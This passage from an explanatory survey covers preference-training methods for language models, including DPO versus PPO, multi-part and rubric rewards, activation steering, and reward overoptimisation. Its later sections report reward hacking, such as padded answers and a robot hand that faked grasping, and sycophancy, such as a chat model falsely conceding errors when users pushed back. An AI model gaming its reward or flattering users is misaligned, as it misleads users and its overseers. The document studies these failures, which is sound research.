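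The results behind the average also differ by ability. PPO was better than DPO at coding on all five sets, by 2.9 points on average, but worse at truthfulness on four of them, by 2.5 points on average. It scored 2.3 points higher on safety, but this came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four sets, the safety scores differed by less than a point. Chatbot Arena's volunteers seem to have favoured some unsafe answers, and PPO reproduced this preference less than DPO did, which makes DPO the more faithful method if those votes count as what people wanted.

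Ivison and colleagues then tested whether a better reward model leads to a better policy. Best-of-n selection improved scores by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one. In PPO training, though, the larger reward model raised the policy's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, with most of the benefit in mathematics. Much of the larger reward model's advantage evidently did not carry over to the policy.

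Xu and colleagues found a larger gap. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of an assistant's answers. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, and the rest were ties. They had first worked out which settings PPO needs, such as large batches of examples, which may be why their result differs from Rafailov and colleagues'. Their most striking result came from programming contests, where PPO solved 22.4 per cent of the problems and DPO solved none. But the reward there came from running the code against tests, so that result has little bearing on human preferences.

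Newer studies cast doubt on a general ranking of the two approaches. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared training methods under identical conditions and found that their order changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) reports win rates on HH-RLHF prompts against the original version of each model, excluding ties. After an imitation stage, DPO won 82.0 per cent with a Qwen model, and training against a reward won 73.8 per cent. With a Gemma model, the figures were 54.2 and 75.9 per cent. Without the imitation stage, DPO fell to about 47 per cent for both families, while the reward method stayed near 70. DPO seems to depend more than the reward method on the model it starts from.

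### The reward model or the fresh answers?

PPO differs from ordinary DPO in at least two ways. It has a separate reward model, and it trains on answers the current policy has just written. A plain comparison of the two methods can't show which difference produces the gain.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) isolated the second difference by training with the same loss, closely related to DPO's, on either old or fresh answers. A model trained on the original comparisons labelled the fresh answers, and a separate "gold" model stood in for true human preferences. Fresh answers gave a higher peak win rate on all four sets of comparisons, and usually a higher win rate at the same distance from the starting model. The advantage was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two sets, and it remained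 when the policies were larger.

Tang and colleagues also found that the policies trained on old answers were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but wrote worse answers themselves. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern within a single run. As DPO training on HH-RLHF went on, the model kept getting better at predicting unseen comparisons, while its win rate rose and then fell. With GRPO, the reward model's score and the win rate rose together. But early on, when both models were still close to their starting point, DPO had the higher win rate at the same distance from it. This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' result, perhaps because Tang and colleagues kept the loss the same, while *Ultra-DPO* compared two different algorithms. Training directly on preferences may therefore be better for a developer who wants only a small change.

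It is harder to test whether the reward model helps without fresh answers, but one experiment by Swamy and colleagues comes close. In their narrow set of comparisons, every summary came from the imitation model. Online DPO from that same model trained on more summaries of the same kind, labelled by the reward model, and did roughly as well as ordinary DPO. The gain appeared only when the reward model scored summaries from a policy that had already moved away from the imitation model. So a reward model seems to add little on answers like those already judged, but it is useful because it can extend those judgements to new kinds of answers.

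Fresh answers can also help without a learned reward model, if they get new labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) used DPO to improve a model that predicts the shape of a protein, with a program that scored each prediction exactly. With 1,000 scores, DPO reached an average accuracy of 0.708 out of 1 when the scores were used on fresh predictions, and no more than 0.57 when they were all used at the start. With 100 scores, the results hardly differed. Doing the same with human feedback would mean asking people about the current model's answers throughout training, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari games.

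Training can benefit from fresh answers without being wholly online. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a version of DPO that updates the model writing the answers only every so many steps, so a developer can choose how fresh the data is. Xu and colleagues tested a coarser version, running DPO in several rounds and using a reward model to label the new answers for each round. On HH-RLHF, as scored by an independent reward model, ordinary DPO got 0.611, DPO in rounds 0.678 and PPO 0.718. Adding a reward model and newer answers to DPO therefore closed about 60 per cent of its gap with PPO.

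On SafeRLHF, a set of human judgements about both safety and helpfulness, ordinary DPO gave safe answers 71.8 per cent of the time when it started from a model that had imitated the set's safe answers. After four rounds it reached 99.9 per cent, level with PPO's 99.5, but its helpfulness score was −2.96, slightly lower than after the first imitation stage and well below PPO's 1.69. Leaving out the pairs in which both answers were equally safe or equally unsafe had a similar effect on ordinary DPO, which scored 95.8 per cent for safety and −2.86 for helpfulness. In these tests, DPO could learn safety, which the labels put first, but not helpfulness as well.

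## Controlling several qualities of behaviour at once

On SafeRLHF, the DPO models became safer but less helpful. A developer who trains with a reward can try to avoid such losses by scoring each quality separately and adding up the scores:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

One reward, r₁, might measure accuracy and another, r₂, brevity, while the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each counts. Raising w₁ makes training favour accuracy more strongly. The effect on brevity depends on which answers the model can give.

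### How weights choose between answers

Suppose the weights on accuracy and brevity add up to 1. Answer A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the accuracy weight, w₁, is 0.60, A gets a reward of 0.66 and B gets 0.68. If w₁ is 0.65, A gets 0.69 and B gets 0.67. Raising w₁ by 0.05 would therefore make a model that always gives the answer with the higher reward switch from B to A, and its brevity score would fall from 0.8 to 0.3.

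How abruptly a trained model switches between the two answers depends on the KL penalty. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 1, the change in weight raises A's share under the ideal policy only from 49.5 to 50.5 per cent. If β is 0.01, A's share rises from 12 to 88 per cent. Standard GRPO also ignores the size of the lead, so in a group containing just these two answers, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1 at either weight, and changing the weight only swaps them.

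Some compromises never score highest, whatever the weights. Answer C scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, so neither A nor B is better on both counts. But C beats A only if w₁ is below 0.5 and beats B only if w₁ is above 0.75, so it never comes first. A model that alternated between A and B would average 0.75 for accuracy and 0.55 for brevity, which is better than C on both, but no user would get a balanced answer. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) warns that weighted sums can lead to some goals being neglected in this way, and that the choice of weights is often subjective.

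Ordinary RLHF also has weights, but they are implicit. Labellers balance the qualities in their heads, and the reward model learns an average of the results. *One Model for All* (2026) describes this as committing to a single average preference, and reserves the word "controllability" for models that vary their behaviour when users state different priorities. With a fixed weighted reward, only the developer can change the balance, and only by training again. Training a model to give varied answers leaves some of the choice until later. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes models trained to give answers that strike different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. Selecting the best of four answers then led to better trade-offs than standard training did.

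### Separate rewards for separate errors

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of multi-part rewards for language models in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained T5-large, a small model by today's standards, to answer questions from supplied passages. People marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The relevance model gave +1 or −1 to every phrase, the factuality model did the same for every sentence, and the completeness model scored the whole answer.

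The same workers also made overall comparisons to train a second model. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, so this is one of the few studies that held human effort roughly constant. Evaluators preferred the model with separate rewards in 30.5 per cent of cases and the model trained on overall comparisons in 24.5 per cent, with ties in the rest. The lead is small, but the second model had been trained on this kind of overall judgement. Narrow questions were also easier to answer consistently. The completeness model predicted 70.9 per cent of its comparisons correctly, while the overall preference model predicted 57.2 per cent.

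The study also allows a rough comparison with imitation. Writing an answer took about 15 minutes, so the 3,853 written answers for the imitation model took about 960 hours. The model with separate rewards used 1,000 written answers and feedback on about 2,800 others, which took about 530 hours in total, and its answers were more factual and complete than the imitation model's.

Wu and colleagues then changed only the weight on relevance, keeping factuality at 0.5 and completeness at 0.3. In the table, relevance is the share of phrases that the reward models judged free of errors, and factuality is the same share for sentences. Completeness is a reward-model score with no fixed range.

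| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Length (shortest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 132 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 146 |

Raising the relevance weight made answers more relevant, as intended, but everything else changed too. The arithmetic of the reward helps explain why. A true but irrelevant sentence made up of two phrases earns 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight once for each phrase. Its net reward is −0.3 at a weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3, and 0.1 at 0.2. Lowering the weight far enough therefore rewards the model for copying background material from the passages, which makes answers longer, more complete and more often correct.

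Removing a reward altogether had larger effects of the same kind. Without the relevance reward, answers became about three quarters longer as the model copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, the model answered without using the passages and invented facts. A developer can use weights to choose a trade-off between qualities, but changing the weight for one quality can also affect others.

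### Rules and checklists as rewards

When a rule defines a quality, a program can supply that part of the reward, as with the brevity bonus in Nemotron 3 Nano's training. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a model to use software tools with one reward for the correct format and another for a correct result.

Adding such rewards together too early can hide the difference between them. Suppose GRPO compares two answers, and each can earn one point for format and one for correctness. If the first answer earns only the format point and the second earns nothing, the totals are 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If the first answer is also correct, the totals are 2 and 0, but the advantages are still +1 and −1, so training doesn't reinforce the answer any more strongly for being correct. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, calls this "reward collapse".

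*GDPO* fixes this by calculating advantages for each reward separately and then adding them. The better answer now gets 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, and a final rescaling across the whole batch keeps that ratio. In the tool-use task, both format and correctness improved more than with GRPO.

No simple rule can judge most medical advice, so developers use rubrics, whose items a language model marks one by one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each question its own list of 7 to 20 items and calculated the reward as

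r = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

where cₖ is 1 if the answer meets item k and 0 if it doesn't. Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall counted for 0.9.

Suppose a rubric has one item of each kind. An answer that misses the essential point but meets the other three items earns 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, while an answer that makes the essential point and the optional one earns 0.45. The essential item is worth more than the others, but an answer can make up for missing it. A developer who wants to make an item mandatory has to express it another way, such as through a fixed penalty like the one for forbidden actions in Nemotron 3.5 Super's training.

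Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking schemes written by physicians. Training with rubrics raised the score by up to 31 per cent compared with training on a single mark from an AI judge. The best results came from showing the judge the rubric and asking for one overall mark, instead of using a formula with fixed weights. Fixed weights offered more control but "can be brittle", according to the researchers.

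They also compared sources of rubrics. Training with human-written rubrics led to a score of 34.8 per cent, compared with 35.9 for AI-written rubrics based on reference answers and 32.0 for AI-written rubrics without them. Expert knowledge evidently helped, but experts didn't have to write the rubrics themselves.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained on one group of rubric items at a time instead of using the weighted sum. The five groups included accuracy, completeness and communication. With the same number of updates, this method scored higher than the weighted sum at all four model sizes. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.788, compared with 0.762 for the weighted sum. The order of the groups affected the result, so the developer has to choose an order instead of weights.

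Their explanation is that averaging blurs the differences between answers. The combined reward had a variance of 0.10 within a group of answers, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate parts. This explanation is incomplete, because the version of GRPO they describe divides by the standard deviation, so shrinking all the differences equally would have no effect. Averaging may do more harm by letting a gain on an easy item cancel a loss on a hard one.

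These rubric studies show that detailed rewards can raise overall quality, but they didn't test whether a developer can change one rubric item without affecting the rest of the behaviour. AI judges also sometimes credit an answer for items it never addresses, a fault that *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit".

### Measuring what else changes

Chang and colleagues tested that stricter kind of control by asking language models to rewrite texts. They used formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each request was to change three of these by between 0.1 and 0.7, on scales from 0 to 1, and leave the fourth alone. They sampled the goals evenly, so that unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as common ones. The main test had 64 texts with 32 goals each.

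The steering error splits into two parts at right angles, so their squares add up:

error² = (error along the requested direction)² + (unrequested movement)²

In the earlier example, the text fell 0.1 short on difficulty and drifted 0.2 on formality. The squares are 0.01 and 0.04, so the unintended change in formality accounts for four fifths of the total squared error. The total would have been the same if the text had overshot the difficulty target by 0.1 instead of falling short.

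Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing each quality's level at random. Larger models were better at moving texts the right distance, and median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion version. Side effects hardly improved with size. Even the best model had a median side-effect score of 0.718, meaning a text with that score moved slightly further sideways than in the requested direction.

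Part of the trouble is that the models change some qualities together. When asked to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 usually made it more formal as well. Its median error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. More detailed prompts helped with the distance but left severe side effects, even when they included an instruction to change nothing else.

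Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model, with the squared steering error as a penalty. They limited the task to difficulty and formality, and each training request changed only one of the two. The table gives average results on new texts. The last two rows come from models rewarded for only one part of the goal. Best-of-128 means picking the one of 128 samples with the lowest steering error.

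| | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best-of-128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on the full error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Chang and colleagues describe the trained model as rivalling best-of-128. The trained model had a clearly smaller total error and needed only one attempt per request, but it had more side effects. The original model's figure for side effects is flattering, though, because that model returned 13 per cent of the texts unchanged, which the trained model never did, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

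The bottom rows of the table show that the other quality drifted when the model was trained only to move the right distance, and that the model trained only to avoid side effects missed its target by more than the original model did. A reward for steerability therefore has to include the qualities that should stay the same, and ordinary writing has very many of them.

The evidence on requests to change both qualities is less encouraging than Chang and colleagues suggest. After training, average side effects rose from 0.216 to 0.322 when difficulty and formality were supposed to move in the same direction, and fell from 0.330 to 0.317 when they were supposed to move in opposite directions. The researchers take the smaller gap between the two kinds of request as a sign that the model had learned to control the qualities more independently, but the gap closed almost entirely because side effects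 increased on the easier requests, those to move both qualities in the same direction.

The reward in this study came from the same formulas that graded the results, not from human feedback. The study therefore tests how well a model can learn to adjust a quality when the reward signal is accurate. Human judgements would make the signal less reliable. For instance, the relevance and factuality models in the 2023 study were right about 70 and 78 per cent of the time.

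### Prompts and internal activations

The simplest alternative to a reward is a prompt, which costs nothing to change and can ask for several qualities in one sentence. Another is *activation steering*, which changes the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers, called activations, at one layer of the model, and v is a *steering vector*. The simplest way to get v is to average the activations on texts that have the quality and subtract the average on texts that lack it. The strength α can be adjusted gradually, which a prompt doesn't allow, and setting it to zero restores the original model.

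*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts and activation steering on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its benchmark, SteerEval, specifies each goal at three levels. For example, the broadest might be to write more redundantly, the middle one to restate each point immediately, and the finest to include the characters "(i.e.,". An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 4 on the requested quality, following the original instruction, and fluency. The benchmark combined these scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score pulled down the total.

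On Gemma 2, prompting averaged 3.10, compared with 2.56 for the best activation method and 0.81 for the unsteered model. Prompting stayed near 3.0 at every level of detail, while the best activation method fell from 2.94 at the broadest level to 1.72 at the finest, and the simple difference of averages fell from 2.76 to 0.07. Changing a model's activations seems to work much better for producing a general style than a specific string of characters.

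For broad personality goals on Gemma 2, the two stronger activation steering methods brought out the requested quality more clearly than prompts did, scoring about 3.15 against 2.57 to 2.71. Losses in fluency and relevance offset most of that advantage.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, the best activation method in SteerEval. RePS learns a steering vector from pairs of answers with and without the requested quality, much as DPO learns from preferred and rejected answers. Preferences can therefore produce an adjustable control without a reward model, although an AI model wrote the answers here. RePS also withstood prompts designed to undo the steering, whereas instructions given in a prompt often failed against them.

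Steering vectors also have side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how 67 behaviours affected one another in three models and found widespread interactions. Some were lopsided, in that steering towards one behaviour could strengthen a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first.

Combining vectors causes further problems. If a developer averages three vectors that point in unrelated directions, each quality gets only a third of its usual push. Adding them at full strength avoids this but disturbs the model more. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small classifier to recognise all the qualities from the activations, then shifted the activations in whatever direction made the classifier detect the requested combination. They tried up to three tones or debating styles at once and compared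 the results with two methods that average vectors. According to a separate classifier, their method did better in every test except one, where it tied with one of the other two. However, an AI judge that read a selection of the answers agreed with the separate classifier about which method was better in only 10 of 15 cases.

### Building the controls into pretraining

A prompt is part of the same input as the rest of the text, so later text can work against it. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on both Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit, where a certain word has a probability of 0.20 in Wikipedia's style and 0.01 in Reddit's. If the model assigns a 90 per cent probability to the text so far being a Wikipedia article, it gives the word a probability of 0.181. A few chatty sentences might reduce that 90 per cent to 10 per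 cent, which lowers the word's probability to 0.029. If a separate input fixes the style as Wikipedia, the word's probability stays at 0.20.

*Conditional pretraining* adds such an input from the beginning. Castillo and colleagues cut their training texts into segments and used another model's activations to label each segment with features of its content and style. Their model, Mancelle-3B, learned to predict each segment from the preceding text and these labels. The part of the network that processes the 844 labels can influence the text but receives no information from it. When generating text, the model predicts labels for the next segment, and a person can shift them towards a desired quality. The person can describe that quality in one sentence, which another small model translates into labels.

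Steering had a stronger effect on Mancelle-3B than prompts, steering vectors or concept-specific fine-tuning had on Pythia, a model of similar size and training. The effect was about as strong as that of prompting two more capable models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, but Mancelle-3B's answers were of lower quality. Steering had a stronger effect on Pythia than on Mancelle-3B after the researchers trained Pythia further to follow steering instructions in its prompt.

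The advantage was clearest when an automated attacker added text to each request to make the model drop the requested quality. Mancelle-3B kept 88 to 92 per cent of its original score for that quality, while prompting kept 26 per cent on Qwen and 19 per cent on SmolLM3. The specially trained Pythia kept 85 per cent. Against a stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, Pythia lost 21 of 47 steered qualities, while Mancelle-3B lost at most 2 of 37. An attacker who could alter the model's internal numbers directly still removed most of the steering.

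A smaller experiment makes it more likely that the design itself was responsible. The researchers trained a 412-million-parameter model with the separate channel and an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data. Under attacks on their inputs, the model with the separate channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the requested quality, while the ordinary model never scored above 0.83.

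This robustness came with a lower score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mancelle-3B scored 35 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Pythia and 57 per cent for Qwen. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap with Pythia to repeating a small dataset almost ten times. They estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as pretraining. Developers also can't add the channel to an existing model. The tests measured only the requested quality, fluency and relevance, so they don't show whether adjusting the tone also changes the formality, for example.

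### Comparisons on equal terms

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison with shared models, tasks and measurements in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, bias, safety and other qualities. Any activation method that expressed the requested concept more strongly than the better of two prompting methods also did more damage overall. The table shows some results for the smaller model on English prompts. All changes are on scales from 0 to 2.

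| Method | Gain in requested concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fine-tuning a few added parameters (LoRA) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (fewer concepts) | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Strongest activation method (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Simple difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Prompting is the best choice here if little else should change, and A-PSR is the best if the concept should be as prominent as possible. In other languages, most methods expressed the concept about as well but reduced relevance more. None of the 23 methods was reinforcement learning, and SteerEval and the tests of Mancelle-3B didn't include it either.

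*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) compared reward training with activation steering in small agents. One agent could reach its goal by an upper or a lower route and took the upper one 43 per cent of the time. The researchers then rewarded the upper route and gave each method the same recorded runs. Fine-tuning on the reward raised the figure to 86 per cent, while three existing activation-steering methods left it between 41 and 49 per cent.

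The simple difference of averages works poorly in this task because the agent's activations at the fork are the same whichever way it is about to turn, so subtracting one set from the other gives zero. Differences appear only after the choice, when they can no longer affect it. Poupart and colleagues' own method builds the steering vector from the reward, by finding the change in activations that would make the rewarded actions more likely, and it reached 82 per cent. When they limited each method to about the same total change in the policy, fine-tuning reached 83 per cent and their method 80. The benefit thus came from the reward, which worked almost as well through a removable vector as through permanent changes to the model.

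They also tested several goals together by teaching a chess model three tactics separately, with 40 puzzles for each, and then combining the adjustments. The reward was again automatic, with one point for choosing the puzzle's listed solution. With both methods, the model improved more on every tactic when all three adjustments were active than when only that tactic's adjustment was. Chess tactics may be unusually compatible, since skill at spotting one probably helps with the others, whereas relevance and completeness conflicted in the 2023 experiment.

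The simplified experiment by Chang and colleagues is the closest thing to a fair test of reward training against prompting in language models. It gave the same model the same requests before and after training. Training cut the steering error by 60 per cent, with a reward calculated from the same formulas as the test. To find out how much of that gain human feedback could deliver, researchers would have to replace those formulas with people's judgements of difficulty and formality, and give the other methods the same judgements to learn from.

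## When behaviour earns the reward but is not what people wanted

A reward model only estimates how people would judge an answer. If it overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common, whether or not the answers are good. The agents that stepped back and forth for praise exploited a similar flaw in their trainers' rewards. Even a reward that correctly predicts people's approval can teach a model to give bad answers, because people sometimes approve of answers that are wrong or bad for them. When people disagree, using a single reward means favouring some people's judgements over others'.

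### How the score and the quality come apart

Suppose that in most of the comparisons used to train a reward model, the better answer was also longer because it contained more information. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. As answers grow from 50 words to 150, the extra words are useful, and both score and quality rise. By 400 words, the language model is padding its answers. Nobody compared a padded answer with a concise one, so the reward model still scores longer answers higher, and each update makes the longest answers more likely. The scores keep rising while quality falls, and each batch of answers is longer and less like anything people have judged.

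Behaviour that earns the reward but is not what people wanted is *overoptimisation*, which many researchers call "reward hacking". In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of trained models they had seen write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

Some errors in a reward model don't have this effect. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average, because noise accounts for half of its lead. Choosing a higher-scoring answer still doesn't lower the expected quality. Gao and colleagues point out that simple noise of this kind therefore can't explain a decline. They attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data,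 where the link between score and quality weakens.

### Measuring the decline

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of a model's answers at many stages of training, and asking people each time is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used those labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and graded the results with the gold one.

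For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants α and β are fitted to the data: α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the errors outweigh the improvement. This β is not the coefficient in the KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It returns to zero at d = 10 and falls to −2.4 at d = 12, where the model is worse than the starting model.

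Those constants make the arithmetic easy, but they describe an unusually robust reward model. The KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion answers per question. In the experiments, the gold score sometimes began to fall before n reached 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted the results for 60,000.

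For reinforcement learning the curve was R = d(α − β ln d), which bends more gradually. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress, so a given d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation for both methods. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation because it was better to begin with, but the gap between its reward-model score and its gold score was about the same as for a smaller model.

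The KL penalty is the standard protection, but in these experiments it helped only as stopping training early would, by keeping the model from being optimised too far. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

How far is too far depends on how many comparisons went into the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve. The largest possible gain in true reward is about

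σ√(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ the spread of true rewards. Once K reaches ln(pM), moving further from the starting model can't bring any more true reward and may lower it. Ten times as many comparisons raise the safe limit by only ln 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n this is more generous than it sounds, because K grows with the logarithm of n, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many answers.

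### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They used seven settings for how strongly training kept a model close to its starting point. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones. With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point. The least constrained models did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest models declined almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

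The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline, so length was not the only feature the models had learned to exaggerate. A developer could not have spotted the problem from the training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting people's choices had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries.

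### Several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel out some of those mistakes. With five models whose errors are independent and equally large, the typical error of the average is smaller than that of a single model by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Averaging does not reduce an error that all five share.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied this idea in experiments with a gold model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested it on human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?* and were less optimistic. They pretrained five copies of a model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two models from different pretraining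 runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. The human comparisons evidently left much of the scoring undetermined, so models trained on them could rate the same answers differently.

Using groups of five reward models gave better results than using one, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs. But some bad habits remained with every group. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat models overused stock answer formats. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as the group grows, the trained model approaches the one that is optimal for the group's average reward. That is the ideal model only if the reward models have no shared bias.

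Using several language models as judges has a similar limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics problems received a smoother reward from a panel of judges than from a single judge. But late in training, the panel's reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell.

### Fresh labels

Collecting new comparisons during training, as in the Atari experiments, attacks the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit. If a developer covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final quality should rise by

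βd ln k

With β = 0.1 and d = 5, four rounds add 0.69 and sixteen add 1.39. The prediction assumes that α and β don't change between rounds and that the distances add up.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold model supplying the preferences instead of people. Overoptimisation generally shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model. For most versions of the method, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method tested. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked much better than using only the newest. Restarting each round from the imitation model was the safest choice, because a model that had overoptimised in an early round often failed to recover later.

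All these gold-model experiments grade a model by the source of its labels. That source is right by design, so the experiments can't show what happens when it is wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and give the example of a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A reward model that perfectly predicted the human judges' ratings would still have rewarded the hand.

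### When people approve of the wrong answer

With language models, the best-studied case is *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chat assistants they tested. When a user challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

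To test whether human feedback encourages models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and then analysed which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

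Training can turn a reward model's modest preference for agreement into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect with the formula for the optimal KL-penalised policy. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 20 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores agreement 1 point above correction. If the KL penalty has a weight of 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, so the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. With a weight of 0.5, it agrees 65 per cent of the time. A model that initially agreed only 1 per cent of the time would reach just 2.7 per cent with a weight of 1, so training does much less damage when the model already corrects the user almost every time.

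Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took questions in which the user expressed a false belief, generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Best-of-n selection increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2. Best-of-n made two kinds of flattery rarer, while some kinds became more common during reinforcement learning. Flattery was already present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward was not its only source.

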